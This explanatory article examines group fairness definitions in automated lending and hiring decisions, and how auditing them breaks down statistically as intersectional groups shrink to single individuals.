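# Fairness to a group of one: what happens to group fairness definitions as the group shrinks to a single person

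## What does it mean for a decision system to be fair to a group?

Algorithmic fairness is a field of computer science and statistics that studies whether automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job interview, treat them justly. Most of its tests compare groups. An auditor picks a protected attribute (a characteristic such as sex or race on which decisions should not unfairly depend), calculates some average for each group, and checks whether the averages are about equal. Researchers call this kind of requirement group fairness. It is appealing partly because an auditor can in principle check it without assuming anything about the population, as Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*.

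*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), for example, cites federal data showing that in 2023 US lenders denied 16.6% of black applicants for conventional home-purchase loans, 12.0% of Hispanic white applicants, 9.0% of Asian applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants. Disparities remain after analysts adjust for credit score, income, debt and loan size. But an auditor could compare groups on averages other than the denial rate, and whether a lender looks fair can depend on which average the auditor chooses.

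### One lender and three tests

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a lender for loans. The lender has a feature profile for each applicant, which is the full list of recorded facts about that person (income, debts, payment history). Two people could in principle have the same profile. A statistical model converts the profile into a score, in this case an estimated chance of repayment. A fixed rule turns the score into a decision, and the model and rule together form a classifier. The outcome is whether the borrower later repays or defaults. Real lenders never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, but this example assumes those outcomes are known.

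To keep the arithmetic short, let the model give only two scores, 80% and 30%, and let the lender approve everyone who gets 80%.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 600 | 500 |
| Score 80%, approved | 600 (480 would repay) | 400 (320 would repay) |
| Score 30%, refused | 400 (120 would repay) | 600 (180 would repay) |
| Approval rate | 60% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 120 of 400, or 30% | 80 of 500, or 16% |
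| False negative rate | 120 of 600, or 20% | 180 of 500, or 36% |

A is the protected attribute, with groups a and b, and S is the score. Ŷ = 1 means the applicant is approved, and Y = 1 means the applicant would repay.

Statistical parity requires equal approval rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b). The lender fails this test because it approves 60% of men and 40% of women. It also falls short of the US four-fifths rule, because the women's approval rate is only two-thirds of the men's. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), that rule rests on the same intuition as statistical parity.

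A lender can satisfy parity while choosing borrowers poorly. This one could approve 200 more women, picked by lot from the 600 with the low score. Both approval rates would then be 60%, but 140 of the extra 200 women would default. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes the same problem in hiring. A company hires from two groups at equal rates but selects carefully from one and carelessly from the other, and the second group ends up with a poor track record because of how the company selected.

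Another kind of test compares error rates between groups. In the example, a false positive is an approval for someone who would default, and a false negative is a refusal for someone who would repay. False positive rates are equal when P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b), and false negative rates are equal when P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = b). Equalised odds requires both. The lender fails both conditions, and it refuses 36% of the women who would have repaid but only 20% of such men. People who build models to predict default commonly treat default as the positive class, which swaps the two error rates, and *Classification* lists this as a frequent source of confusion.

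Calibration concerns the score, not the decision. Among people given a score of 30%, about 30% should have the predicted outcome, and the group version requires this within each group: P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s, for every score s and every group a. The lender's scores meet this condition. Among applicants who score 80%, 480 of 600 men and 320 of 400 women would repay, which is 80% of each group. Among those who score 30%, 120 of 400 men and 180 of 600 women would repay, which is 30% of each. Calibration describes the set of people who share a score, and *Classification* warns against treating the score as an individual probability, the chance of an outcome for one particular person.

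Real scores can fail this test. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a fintech lender, found that the lender's risk estimates were out of line with actual defaults by race and gender. When the auditors added race and gender to the model, its estimates matched default rates for every group. Approvals under the corrected model would have fallen by 3 percentage points for black borrowers and half a point for men, so the original scores had been too generous to both. Lenders cannot legally make this correction, because US fair lending law bars underwriting models from using race or gender.

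The example lender's mixed result is no accident of the numbers. More of the men than of the women would repay, 60% against 50%. When base rates differ like this, equal error rates and calibration cannot both hold for the same score or decision, except in what *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls highly restrictive cases. The reason shows in the share of approved applicants who go on to repay. Let p be a group's base rate, TPR the share of its good payers whom the lender approves, and FPR its false positive rate. The share who repay is then

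TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)).

If two groups have the same TPR and FPR but different values of p, the share of approved applicants who repay must differ between them, unless the lender makes no false approvals or approves no good payers. For instance, the lender could equalise its errors by refusing 89 of the 600 high-scoring men and approving 68 of the 600 low-scoring women, all chosen at random. Each sex would then have a false positive rate of about 26% and a false negative rate of about 32%, but 80% of the approved men would repay, compared with 73% of the approved women. The score would still be calibrated, but an approval would no longer be equally good evidence of repayment for both sexes.

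### Why auditors began to divide groups

Choosing among these tests is hard even with two groups, and all of them share a weakness that comes from averaging. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) points out that a system can pass them while giving some members of a disadvantaged group poor scores, so long as other members get scores high enough to compensate. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) write in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* that constraints on averages over large populations "promise essentially nothing" about the treatment of any one person.

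The obvious fix is to compare smaller groups. In *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, Gohar and Cheng (2023) trace this idea to Kimberlé Crenshaw's 1989 work on intersectionality, which holds that a black woman's experience of discrimination differs from that of women in general and black people in general. An intersectional group is a set of people who share a combination of protected attributes, such as women over 60 of one ethnicity. The survey's standard example from computing is a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found that gender classification software had larger accuracy disparities for black women than an audit by race or sex alone would reveal.

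A hiring experiment shows how averaging over a group can hide differences within it. As VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) describes it, researchers wrote about 361,000 fictitious résumés, assigned the qualifications at random, chose names to signal race and sex, and had five language models score them out of 100. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, black women scored 0.379 points above equally qualified white men, white women 0.223 above, and black men 0.303 below. If the four groups are the same size, black candidates average 0.04 points above white men and white candidates average 0.11 above, a gap of 0.07. The gap between black women and black men is 0.68, nearly ten times as large. An audit by race alone would have found almost no difference, while one by sex alone would have found an advantage for women but missed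 that black men scored lower than white men.

Kearns and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simple example in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. Race (black or white) and sex (male or female) are distributed evenly and independently through the population, and a classifier approves only black men and white women.

A classifier can satisfy statistical parity exactly by race and by sex, yet have the largest possible gap in approval rates between groups defined by both. For example, suppose a classifier receives 400 applicants: 100 black men, 100 white men, 100 black women and 100 white women. If it approves all the black men and white women and rejects everyone else, the approval rate is 50% for men, for women, for black applicants and for white applicants. But the rate is 100% for black men and white women, and zero for black women and white men.

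Error rates don't reveal the problem any earlier. Suppose half of the applicants in each combination of race and sex would repay. Of the 100 men who would default, the classifier approves the 50 who are black, so the false positive rate for men is 50%. It is also 50% for women, for black applicants and for white applicants. Within each combination of race and sex, the rate is again either 100% or zero. In this example, calibration doesn't reveal the problem even at that level. Half of any approved applicants in each of these groups would repay, and so would half of any refused applicants, so an approval is equally uninformative about everybody. A calibration check would find no difference between black women and the other groups, even though a black woman with perfect finances has no chance of a loan.

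Kearns and colleagues named the pattern fairness gerrymandering, though it can arise without anyone intending it. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) explains that the name refers to drawing electoral districts so that results look fair while one party keeps a systematic advantage.

The arithmetic runs in one direction only. The approval rate for women is a weighted average of the rates for black women and white women:

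P(Ŷ = 1 | woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | black woman) × P(black | woman) + P(Ŷ = 1 | white woman) × P(white | woman).

*Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) notes that parity across intersectional groups guarantees parity for each attribute alone, because if every intersectional group has the same rate, any average over those groups has that rate too. The converse does not hold, since the averages can be equal while the intersectional groups have almost any rates. An auditor with enough data can therefore test the intersectional groups first without missing a disparity in any single attribute.

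Kearns and colleagues tested whether ordinary models gerrymander without being designed to. They trained classifiers on four datasets, covering violent crime in US communities, bar exam results, student grades and adult incomes. They equalised false positive rates for each protected attribute separately, then searched for subgroups with unequal rates. On three of the datasets, equalising by single attributes left far more subgroup unfairness than a method that targeted subgroups directly. On the bar exam data, it largely produced subgroup fairness as well. The study shows that gerrymandering can arise unintentionally, but it is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because the datasets were small (396 to 2,053 records) and the researchers measured fairness on the same records they had trained on.

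Later audits point the same way. *Failing on Bias Mitigation* (2026) reports that a neural network trained on government data performed fairly for people in the category "Africa" but significantly unfairly for those in "Africa Muslim". *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue* (2026) found larger disparities in medical prediction models by race and gender together than by either alone, on every measure it used. A group's rate always lies between the rates of its parts, so dividing groups can never narrow the gap between the highest and lowest rates, and the size of the increase is more informative than the fact that there was one. The clinical study also suggests that its disparities may come less from group identity itself than from factors associated with it, such as other illnesses and medication.

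The argument for dividing applicants by two attributes also supports dividing them by more. An auditor who has split applicants by race and sex can add age, religion, disability and national origin, and each yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of combinations. Eleven such attributes make 2,048 combinations, more than the example lender has applicants. Kearns and colleagues recognized that equal rates can't be required for every conceivable group, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group made up of exactly the people it got wrong. Their proposal covers a very large but structured collection of groups and stops well short of single people. If the division continues, each group ends up with one person or nobody in it, and a promise about averages becomes a promise to each individual. What is left of the guarantee then, and could anyone check it?

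Researchers use "individual fairness" to mean two different things. One is the one-person limit, which is what a group fairness definition requires when every group contains a single person or a single feature profile. The other is similarity-based fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012. It doesn't use groups and requires only that people who are close on a task-relevant measure get close decisions.

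## What happens to a fairness measurement as the group gets smaller?

An audit with k yes-or-no attributes has 2^k groups, and attributes with more than two values increase that number faster, while the number of people stays the same. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, imagine a survey that offers six religions, seven races, 20 countries of origin and three sexual orientations. These options produce 2,520 groups, and they point out that it is unclear where an auditor should stop dividing. The example lender, with 2,000 applicants, would average less than one applicant per group.

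People are also spread unevenly across groups, so some groups become very small long before the average group does. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examines Adult, a set of 48,842 US census records that fairness researchers often use. Some groups defined by race and gender have fewer than 50 members, and many defined by race and a ten-year age band have exactly one. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme case, a dataset of 1,994 US communities with 18 yes-or-no attributes. Of the 262,144 possible combinations of those attributes, 1,180 occur in the data, and all but five of these contain 19 communities or fewer.

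### How the margin of error grows

A lender could object that it knows exactly what share of each group it approved, so there is nothing to estimate. That is true of last year's decisions. But an auditor usually wants to know how the system treats a group in general, including people who have yet to apply, and for that purpose past applicants are only a sample. If the lender's true approval rate for a group is p and the sample has n members, the observed rate will fall within this margin of p about 90% of the time:

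1.64 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If the true approval rate is 70%, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points either way for a group of 1,000 people, 8 for a group of 100, and 24 for a group of 10. A group of 10 could easily show an approval rate of 50% or 90% even when the lender treats it exactly like everyone else. The margin shrinks in proportion to the square root of the group's size, so halving it takes four times as many people.

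The margin-of-error formula fails at n = 1. An auditor doesn't know p and has to substitute the observed rate, which for one person can only be 0 or 1. Either value makes p(1 − p) equal to zero, so the formula gives a margin of zero when the auditor knows least. An exact interval, calculated from the binomial distribution without the formula's approximation, avoids this error but is almost uninformative. The 90% interval for the true rate runs from 5% to 100% after one approval and from 0% to 95% after one refusal.

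The false precision causes harm in practice because common tests divide a group's gap by its estimated standard error. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes the problem that arises when developers use such a test to train a model. In a tiny group, the observed rate easily reaches 0 or 1, so the estimated variance falls toward zero and the ratio grows without bound. A few tiny groups can then dominate the calculation.

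### Why the worst gap looks large by chance

Audits of many groups often report the gap between the best-treated and worst-treated group. Suppose 5,000 people apply for a loan and each has a 70% chance of approval. If an auditor splits them into five groups of 1,000, the highest and lowest approval rates will typically differ by about 3 percentage points. With 100 groups of 50, the typical difference is about 32 points. The gap grows without any change in the lender's behavior because each rate is noisier and there are more rates from which to pick the extremes.

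Lum and colleagues tested six common summaries of disparity, including this one, on simulated data. They divided 5,000 people evenly into anywhere from five to 150 groups and gave each group a known true rate. All six summaries overstated the true disparity, and the error grew with the number of groups. An auditor who compares a model's disparities across 15 age bands and 40 languages could therefore conclude that language is the bigger problem even if the true disparity is the same for both.

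For one summary, the variance of the rates across groups, the overstatement has a simple formula. On average,

measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the groups' rates.

Lum and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of the last term. They also correct for the noise added by bootstrapping, which estimates a margin of error by repeatedly resampling the data. In simulations with 100 groups and no true disparity, the usual 95% bootstrap interval never contained the right answer in 1,000 attempts, while the corrected interval contained it more than 99% of the time. On the Adult data, the uncorrected method found clear differences by race and by age in how often a model recognised high earners, but after correction the differences could have been zero.

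This correction also depends on group size. For a group of n people with observed rate Y, the estimated noise to subtract is Y(1 − Y)/n, which is zero for any group of one because Y must be 0 or 1. If every group has a single member and everyone has a 70% chance of approval, the correction will remove none of the measured variance of about 0.21, even though all of it is noise.

### How small is too small to test?

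Many audits ignore sampling error and compare each gap with a fixed cut-off. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) show that this can give unstable results. They randomly split records from COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, 20 times, and trained and audited a model each time. For one small group, a 10-point cut-off signalled unfairness in about half of the splits. On the Adult data, the same cut-off missed a gap of less than 10 points in a group so large that chance was an implausible explanation.

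An alternative test adapts to group size. When there are at least 30 approvals and 30 refusals both inside and outside the group, it uses a standard normal approximation. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian calculation that initially treats every possible refusal rate for the group as equally likely, then updates on the decisions. An auditor flags the group if the resulting 95% interval for the gap excludes zero.

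They use this test to work out how extreme a group's outcomes must be before an auditor can flag it. If the system refuses 30% of everyone, a group of ten needs at least six refusals to be flagged. It needs at least eight if the overall rate is 40%, and nine if it is 50%. If the system refuses 90% of everyone, a group can be flagged only if it has at least 35 members and all of them are refused. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara's doctoral thesis, calls the smallest detectable disparity for a given group size the resolution limit. The researchers use the term "no-power" zone for groups too small to be flagged whatever their outcomes.

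A short calculation reproduces the edge of that zone. Let q be the refusal rate outside the group, and assume enough people are outside it to measure q accurately. If the lender refuses all n members of the group, the Bayesian probability that the group's true refusal rate is below q is q^(n+1). The auditor can flag the group only when this probability falls below 2.5%. At q = 0.9, the group must have at least 35 people, as Ferrara and colleagues found. The example lender refuses half of its applicants, so q is about 0.5 and the minimum is five, which means the lender could refuse everyone in a group of four without being flagged.

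When refusals are rare, the same calculation can flag a group of one after a single refusal. If q is 0.1, that refusal gives 0.1², or 1%, which is low enough for the test to flag the group. A lender that refuses 10% of every group would still have one in ten of these one-person groups flagged. This happens because the calculation starts from the assumption that a refusal rate of 80% is as likely as one of 8%. That assumption, which Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge is a modelling choice, largely determines the result for a group of one.

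Testing many groups makes the limit stricter. If a system treated all 2,520 groups in the survey example equally and each test had a 5% false alarm rate, an auditor should expect about 126 false alarms. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With a refusal rate of 50%, an ordinary binomial test could then detect unequal treatment only in a group of at least 16 people, all refused, compared with five people for a single test.

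These minimums apply to the most extreme treatment possible, and detecting ordinary disparities takes far more data. *KAISEN* (2026), a benchmark for auditing clinical risk models, estimates the chance of detecting a true difference of 5 percentage points in error rates. With 500 patients per group, the chance is 9%, barely above the 5% false alarm rate. It rises to 73% with 8,000 patients per group and 88% with 12,000. None of the benchmark's 78 groups has 8,000 patients. The median group has 308, and the smallest intersectional group, black patients without insurance, has 30. Audits need this many patients partly because an error rate is calculated from only part of a group. For example, the share of sick patients whom a model misses depends only on the patients who are sick.

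Failing to find a gap is therefore weak evidence that there is none. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) distinguishes several findings: the data may show a gap larger than some tolerance, a gap that might be within the tolerance, or no gap that the auditor can certify. Small groups don't always fall in the last category. In the COMPAS data, the paper examines the share of people predicted to reoffend who actually did. For a group of 27 white defendants over 45, one of its methods puts that share at least 12 percentage points below the overall average. That bound comes from an interval that treats the group as if it were the only one examined, so it doesn't account for the many other groups in which a gap could have appeared by chance.

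Acting on gaps that may be noise can also make a model's predictions worse. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes counting only the part of a gap that lies beyond its margin of error, and training models to reduce only the gaps that are large compared with their sampling noise. One of its experiments used German credit records, with 500 people for training and 32 groups of about 16 members each. Almost no gap could be statistically distinguished from noise. When the researchers removed the safeguard and penalised every gap heavily, the model's prediction error on new data (its log loss) rose from about 0.53 to 0.69. A model that gave every applicant a 50% chance would also score 0.69, so the heavy penalty had removed most of the model's predictive ability. However, the paper acknowledges that training with the safeguard does little to help a small group that really is treated worse if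 the data are insufficient to establish it.

More data would lower the resolution limit. Statistical models that pool information across similar groups would also lower it, but they require assumptions about how the groups resemble one another. Neither removes the limit for single people, and there are proofs that no test can do so without assumptions. Auditors and developers have to decide what to do about groups below the limit.

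### Weighting each gap by the size of the group

Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's gap by its share of the population and require the result to stay below a tolerance, γ:

|approval rate in the group − approval rate overall| × share of population in the group ≤ γ.

Weighting a group's gap by its share of the applicants solves the statistical problem. The example lender approves half of its 2,000 applicants. For a group of ten, the margin of error on the approval rate is about 26 points, but the group is only 0.5% of the applicants, so weighting reduces the margin to 0.13 points. For the 1,000 women, the margin is 2.6 points before weighting and 1.3 after. The weighted gap can therefore be measured more precisely in small groups than in large ones, and an auditor can check a very large number of groups without random error obscuring the results.

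The weighting also removes protection from small groups. A gap can't be larger than 100 points, so a group whose share of the population is below γ satisfies the condition however badly the lender treats it. With γ at 1%, this applies to every group of 19 or fewer among the lender's applicants. In practice, somewhat larger groups are unprotected too. The lender approves only half of all applicants, so refusing an entire group creates a gap of about 50 points, and a group of 39 still satisfies the condition. Gohar and Cheng make the same criticism in their survey, that the weighting may fail to protect small groups even from severe unfairness.

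Choosing a smaller γ doesn't solve this, because a tolerance tight enough to protect a group of ten would also flag trivial gaps in large groups. If the lender refuses everyone in a group of ten, the weighted gap is 0.25 points. Women, who are half the applicants, have the same weighted gap if their approval rate differs from the overall rate by half a point. Ferrara and colleagues compared weighted gaps with the results of their own test on COMPAS and Adult, and found no single cut-off that separated the groups with statistically significant gaps from the rest.

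Weighting can also discourage an organisation from collecting more data on a small group. Suppose a group's approval rate is 70 percentage points below the overall rate and the group makes up 2% of the records. The weighted gap is 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014. If the organisation gathers more records from the group until it makes up 20% of the data, and the gap stays the same, the weighted gap becomes 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The organisation's fairness score is now ten times worse, although it hasn't changed how it treats anyone. An auditor could prevent this by weighting with census shares instead of data shares, but then the group would again have very little effect on the score.

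### Leaving out the smallest groups

Kim and colleagues take a more direct approach and ignore any intersectional group below a chosen size. This could leave out a person who belongs only to tiny groups, so their method always keeps the large groups defined by one attribute, and their experiments also keep those defined by each pair of attributes. For a black woman over 60 from a small religious minority, the audit might ignore the group defined by all four attributes, but she would still count as a woman, as a black applicant and as a black woman.

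They support the threshold with a bound on how far the measured disparity can stray from the true one. Ignoring some smaller terms, the error is proportional to

√(log(number of groups) / size of the smallest group).

The error depends on the number of groups only through its logarithm, so going from 100 groups to 10,000 raises the error by about 40%. Reducing the smallest group from 1,000 people to ten makes the error ten times larger. An auditor can therefore check many groups as long as none of them is tiny.

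How many groups the threshold excludes depends on the data. For the 1,994 communities, Kim and colleagues set it at 1% of the records, which excludes 1,175 of the 1,180 intersectional groups. Their members still count in the groups defined by one or two attributes, and 18 attributes allow 648 such groups. But equal rates in those groups don't rule out gerrymandering among groups defined by three attributes. For example, a lender could approve only people with an odd number of "yes" answers on three independent yes-or-no attributes, each of which divides the population in half. Every group defined by one or two of the attributes would then have an approval rate of exactly 50%, while every group defined by all three would have a rate of either 100% or zero.

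The method's results confirm that excluded groups benefit little. When Kim and colleagues varied the threshold, the method stayed fair to large groups throughout, while medium-sized groups needed a moderate setting. Even a low threshold could not guarantee fairness for small groups, because equal rates in the training data didn't carry over to new data. Kim and colleagues report that their method outperforms its competitors on the communities data, but their score for intersectional groups multiplies each gap by group size, so a failure in a group of five would barely change it. Lum and colleagues object to dropping small groups for a different reason, because the smallest groups are often already marginalised and leaving them out can marginalise them further.

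### Testing against a minimum standard

*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) argues that checking fairness for small groups raises moral as well as statistical questions about method, and sketches a proposal that uses simple hypothesis tests. Such a test can compare each group with a minimum standard rather than with another group. The auditor can start by presuming either that the system meets the standard for a group (the optimistic version) or that it falls short (the pessimistic version), and keeps that presumption until the data show otherwise.

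Suppose a lender must approve at least 60% of the people in each group who would repay. If both versions of the test allow a 5% chance of wrongly abandoning the presumption, the results depend on how many people in the group would repay, as follows.

| Group members who would repay | Optimist finds a violation | Pessimist clears the lender | Presumption decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51 or fewer approved | 69 or more approved | 52 to 68 |
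| 10 | 2 or fewer approved | 9 or more approved | 3 to 8 |
| 1 | Never | Never | 0 or 1 |

In a group of ten, the optimist will miss most real violations. If the lender's true approval rate for these people is only 40%, the optimist finds a violation 17% of the time. The pessimist often fails to clear a fair lender. If the true rate is 80%, the pessimist clears the lender only 38% of the time. With 100 people and the same approval rates, both tests are right about 99% of the time or more.

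Both versions keep small groups in the audit and, unlike size weighting, apply the same standard to them as to large groups. Making a favoured group worse off also doesn't help a lender meet a minimum standard, because refusing more men doesn't raise the approval rate for women. But a minimum standard permits any amount of inequality above the minimum. Among applicants who would repay, the example lender approves 80% of men and 64% of women, and it would pass both versions for both sexes despite the 16-point gap.

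The choice of presumption decides who bears the risk when data is scarce. The optimist presumes that a lender with few records from a group meets the standard, so collecting more can only lead to a finding against the lender, and the group bears the risk of undetected mistreatment. The pessimist's rule gives the lender a reason to collect data, because it can't be cleared otherwise, but a fair lender may be unable to find enough people if the group is small in the population itself. For a group of one, no decision by the lender can change either verdict. If the lender refuses the group's only member, who would have repaid, the optimist still presumes that it meets the standard, and if it approves that person, the pessimist still presumes that it doesn't.

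## What do group fairness definitions require when the group is one person?

Four people apply for loans. A and B would repay, C and D would default, and the lender approves A and C. An auditor who compares A and B with C and D finds no disparity, because the approval rate and the accuracy are both 50% in each pair. When each person is treated as a separate group, the accuracy is 100% for A and D and 0% for B and C.

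Whether the two groups have equal accuracy depends on how the auditor pairs people. If the auditor puts A with D and B with C, the accuracies are 100% and 0%. When each group is one person, the auditor has no pairing to choose, and the audit shows every difference that averaging could hide. A definition's requirements for the lender then depend on what "one person" means.

### A profile or a person

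A group of one could be either a feature profile or an individual. Suppose the lender knows only whether each applicant owns a home, and approves those who do. A and C own homes, and B and D don't. "Homeowner" is a profile that A and C share and other people could share too, and it has a repayment rate, here 50%. An individual such as A either repays or doesn't. No rule based on home ownership can approve A and refuse C, because the lender can't tell them apart.

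Records that contain only a few facts sort people into types, and a prediction for a type can naturally be read as the share of its members who have the outcome. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) point out in *Outcome Indistinguishability* that this reading fails when records are so detailed that each person's profile is unique. A lender that has an applicant's online transactions and browsing history may find nobody else with the same profile to average over. It can still suppose that each applicant has an individual probability of repaying, but Dwork and colleagues note that these probabilities might all be 0 or 1.

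People easily mistake a frequency in a group for one person's risk. *On Individual Risk* (2014) discusses the actor Angelina Jolie's statement that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. The figure appears to come from the website of Myriad Genetics, which put the risk by age 70 at up to 87% for people with a mutation in either of two genes. That is a frequency among carriers, and the paper raises the question of whether Jolie or her doctor was right to treat it as her own risk.

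### What each definition requires

Most of the definitions require different things for profiles and for actual people. The middle column assumes that the lender decides from the profile alone, perhaps with some randomness.

| Definition | If each group is a profile | If each group is an actual person |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The same chance of approval for every profile | The same chance of approval for every person |
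| Equalised odds | The same chance of approval for every profile, if any profile includes both people who would repay and people who would default | One chance of approval for everyone who would repay, and one for everyone who would default |
| Equal accuracy | The same error rate for every profile, which can't be lower than the best possible rate for the least predictable profile | The same chance of error for every person |
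| Calibration | A score equal to the profile's true repayment rate | A score of 100% for everyone who would repay and 0% for everyone else |

Statistical parity ignores outcomes, so it requires the same thing in both columns. A fixed rule can treat every applicant equally only by approving all of them or none. A lender that randomises can hold a lottery in which everyone has the same chance of approval. Either way, the lender must ignore everything it knows about the applicants. The lender with 2,000 applicants approves 1,000 of them, of whom 800 would repay. If it picked 1,000 by lottery, only about 550 would repay.

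Even a relaxed requirement can make the lender's decisions less accurate. Suppose the lender applied the four-fifths rule to individuals, so that nobody's chance of approval could be less than 80% of anybody else's. Even if it knew exactly who would repay, its best policy would be to approve all of them along with 80% of those who would default. That policy would be correct for 64% of applicants, compared with 75% for its existing rule, which relies on imperfect scores.

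Equalised odds does take outcomes into account. A person who would repay can't be a false positive, and one who would default can't be a false negative, so each person has only one error rate. Under a fixed rule, that rate is 0 or 100%, and the lender can satisfy equalised odds by being right about everyone, being wrong about everyone, approving everyone or refusing everyone. A lender that used randomness could also, for example, give everyone who would repay a 90% chance of approval and everyone who would default a 10% chance. But it could do this on purpose only if it already knew who would repay, and then it could avoid the errors altogether. Errors spread this evenly are easier to imagine as an accident, such as a clerk mistyping one in ten of an otherwise perfect lender's decisions.

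The same definition is harsher when each group is a profile. Homeowners who would repay and homeowners who would default have the same chance of approval, because the lender can't tell them apart:

P(approved | would repay, profile x) = P(approved | would default, profile x) = P(approved | profile x).

That number is both the profile's true positive rate and its false positive rate. Equalised odds requires each rate to be the same for every profile, so if homeowners have a 50% chance of approval, everyone else must have a 50% chance too. One profile that includes both kinds of borrower is enough to turn equalised odds into statistical parity.

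Equal accuracy is less restrictive. Suppose the lender's two scores, 80% and 30%, are correct and each belongs to one profile. Approving the high scorers and refusing the low scorers gives error rates of 20% and 30%. The lender can't lower the 30%, so to equalize the rates it has to make more mistakes about the high scorers, for instance by refusing one in six of them at random. Overall accuracy falls from 75% to 70%, and nobody with a low score benefits. If even one profile has a repayment rate of 50%, any rule is wrong about half of its members, so equal accuracy requires a 50% error rate for every profile.

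Calibration for a profile requires the score to match the true repayment rate of people with that profile, so 50% is correct for homeowners. When the group is one actual person, the repayment rate is either 0 or 100%, so only a perfect prediction is calibrated. A score of, say, 70% would be right if A had a 70% individual probability of repaying, but Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, call such probabilities "fundamentally unknowable" because they concern outcomes that happen only once.

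Randomness can make calibration easy to satisfy and nearly worthless. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) considers forecasts that give the chance of an outcome at or below each possible level. It requires that, for every profile, the forecast chance of an outcome at or below the actual one be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A forecaster of incomes could achieve this by drawing a number r uniformly between 0 and 1 for each person, then announcing an r chance that the person earns nothing and a 1 − r chance that they earn more than a trillion dollars. Whatever the person actually earns, the forecast chance of that income or less is r. The paper acknowledges that for most tasks some randomised forecaster meets the condition trivially, so it also requires forecasts to be sharp.

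There is another way to turn a group definition into an individual one, which is to compare protected groups only among people with the same profile. Kamishima (2023) does this in *Re-formalization of Individual Fairness*. His version of statistical parity requires, for every profile x that leaves out the protected attribute,

P(approved | man, profile x) = P(approved | woman, profile x).

He adapts equalised odds and calibration in the same way. The adapted definitions are much weaker than the one-person limit, because a lender can still treat different profiles differently. Any rule that ignores sex satisfies the parity version, even if men's and women's profiles differ so much that it approves far more men. *FairBED* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off. With no profile information, the condition is ordinary statistical parity, and each fact the lender adds to the profile allows any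 disparity that results from using it. Once every profile is unique, there are no two people for the condition to compare.

### Can an accurate classifier be fair to groups of one?

Balashankar and Lees (2019), in *Fairness Sample Complexity and the Case for Human Intervention*, write that when some group in a dataset has one member or none, "any classifier which achieves non-trivial accuracy can never be fair". They call this evident, give no proof and don't say which definition of group fairness they mean. Groups with no members raise separate problems, but the claim about groups of one can be checked against the four applicants.

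| Lender's rule | Chance of approval for A, B, C, D | Chance of a correct decision for A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| Approve A and C | 100%, 0%, 100%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0%, 100% |
| Approve everyone | 100%, 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% |
| Flip a coin for each | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% |
| Approve A and B | 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Approve A and B, but a clerk reverses one decision in ten | 90%, 90%, 10%, 10% | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% |

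The claim holds for statistical parity. The only rules in the table that give everyone the same chance of approval are the coin flip and approving everyone, and both are right half the time. With a fixed rule, one single-person group is enough to cause this problem, even if the other groups are larger, because that group's approval rate must be 0 or 100%, and parity then requires the same rate for everybody else.

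A lender that randomises can avoid the problem if the other groups are large. It could approve the most creditworthy half of the men and of the women, then flip a coin for one applicant who belongs to neither group. Every group would have an expected approval rate of 50%, and the lender's decisions would still be accurate for almost everyone. The lender would have to give up accuracy only if every group were a single person, because every applicant would then need the same chance of approval.

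The claim is false for error rates. A lender that approves only A and B makes no errors, so its error rates are equal however an auditor divides the applicants. Scores of 100% for A and B and 0% for C and D would also be calibrated. If only one group has a single member, the lender needn't be perfect. Suppose that member would repay. The lender satisfies equalised odds wherever the rates are defined if it approves every good payer and wrongly approves 20% of the bad payers in each large group.

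Still, the perfect classifier is a narrow exception. No rule based on people's profiles can be perfect when people with the same profile have different outcomes. For example, a lender that knows only who owns a home can't approve A and B while refusing C and D. So when every group is a single person, the claim is false in general but close to the truth for most real lenders.

### What is a rate for one person?

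A group's error rate is an average over its members. For one person, the average has to be over something else, and that choice affects how useful the fairness guarantee is.

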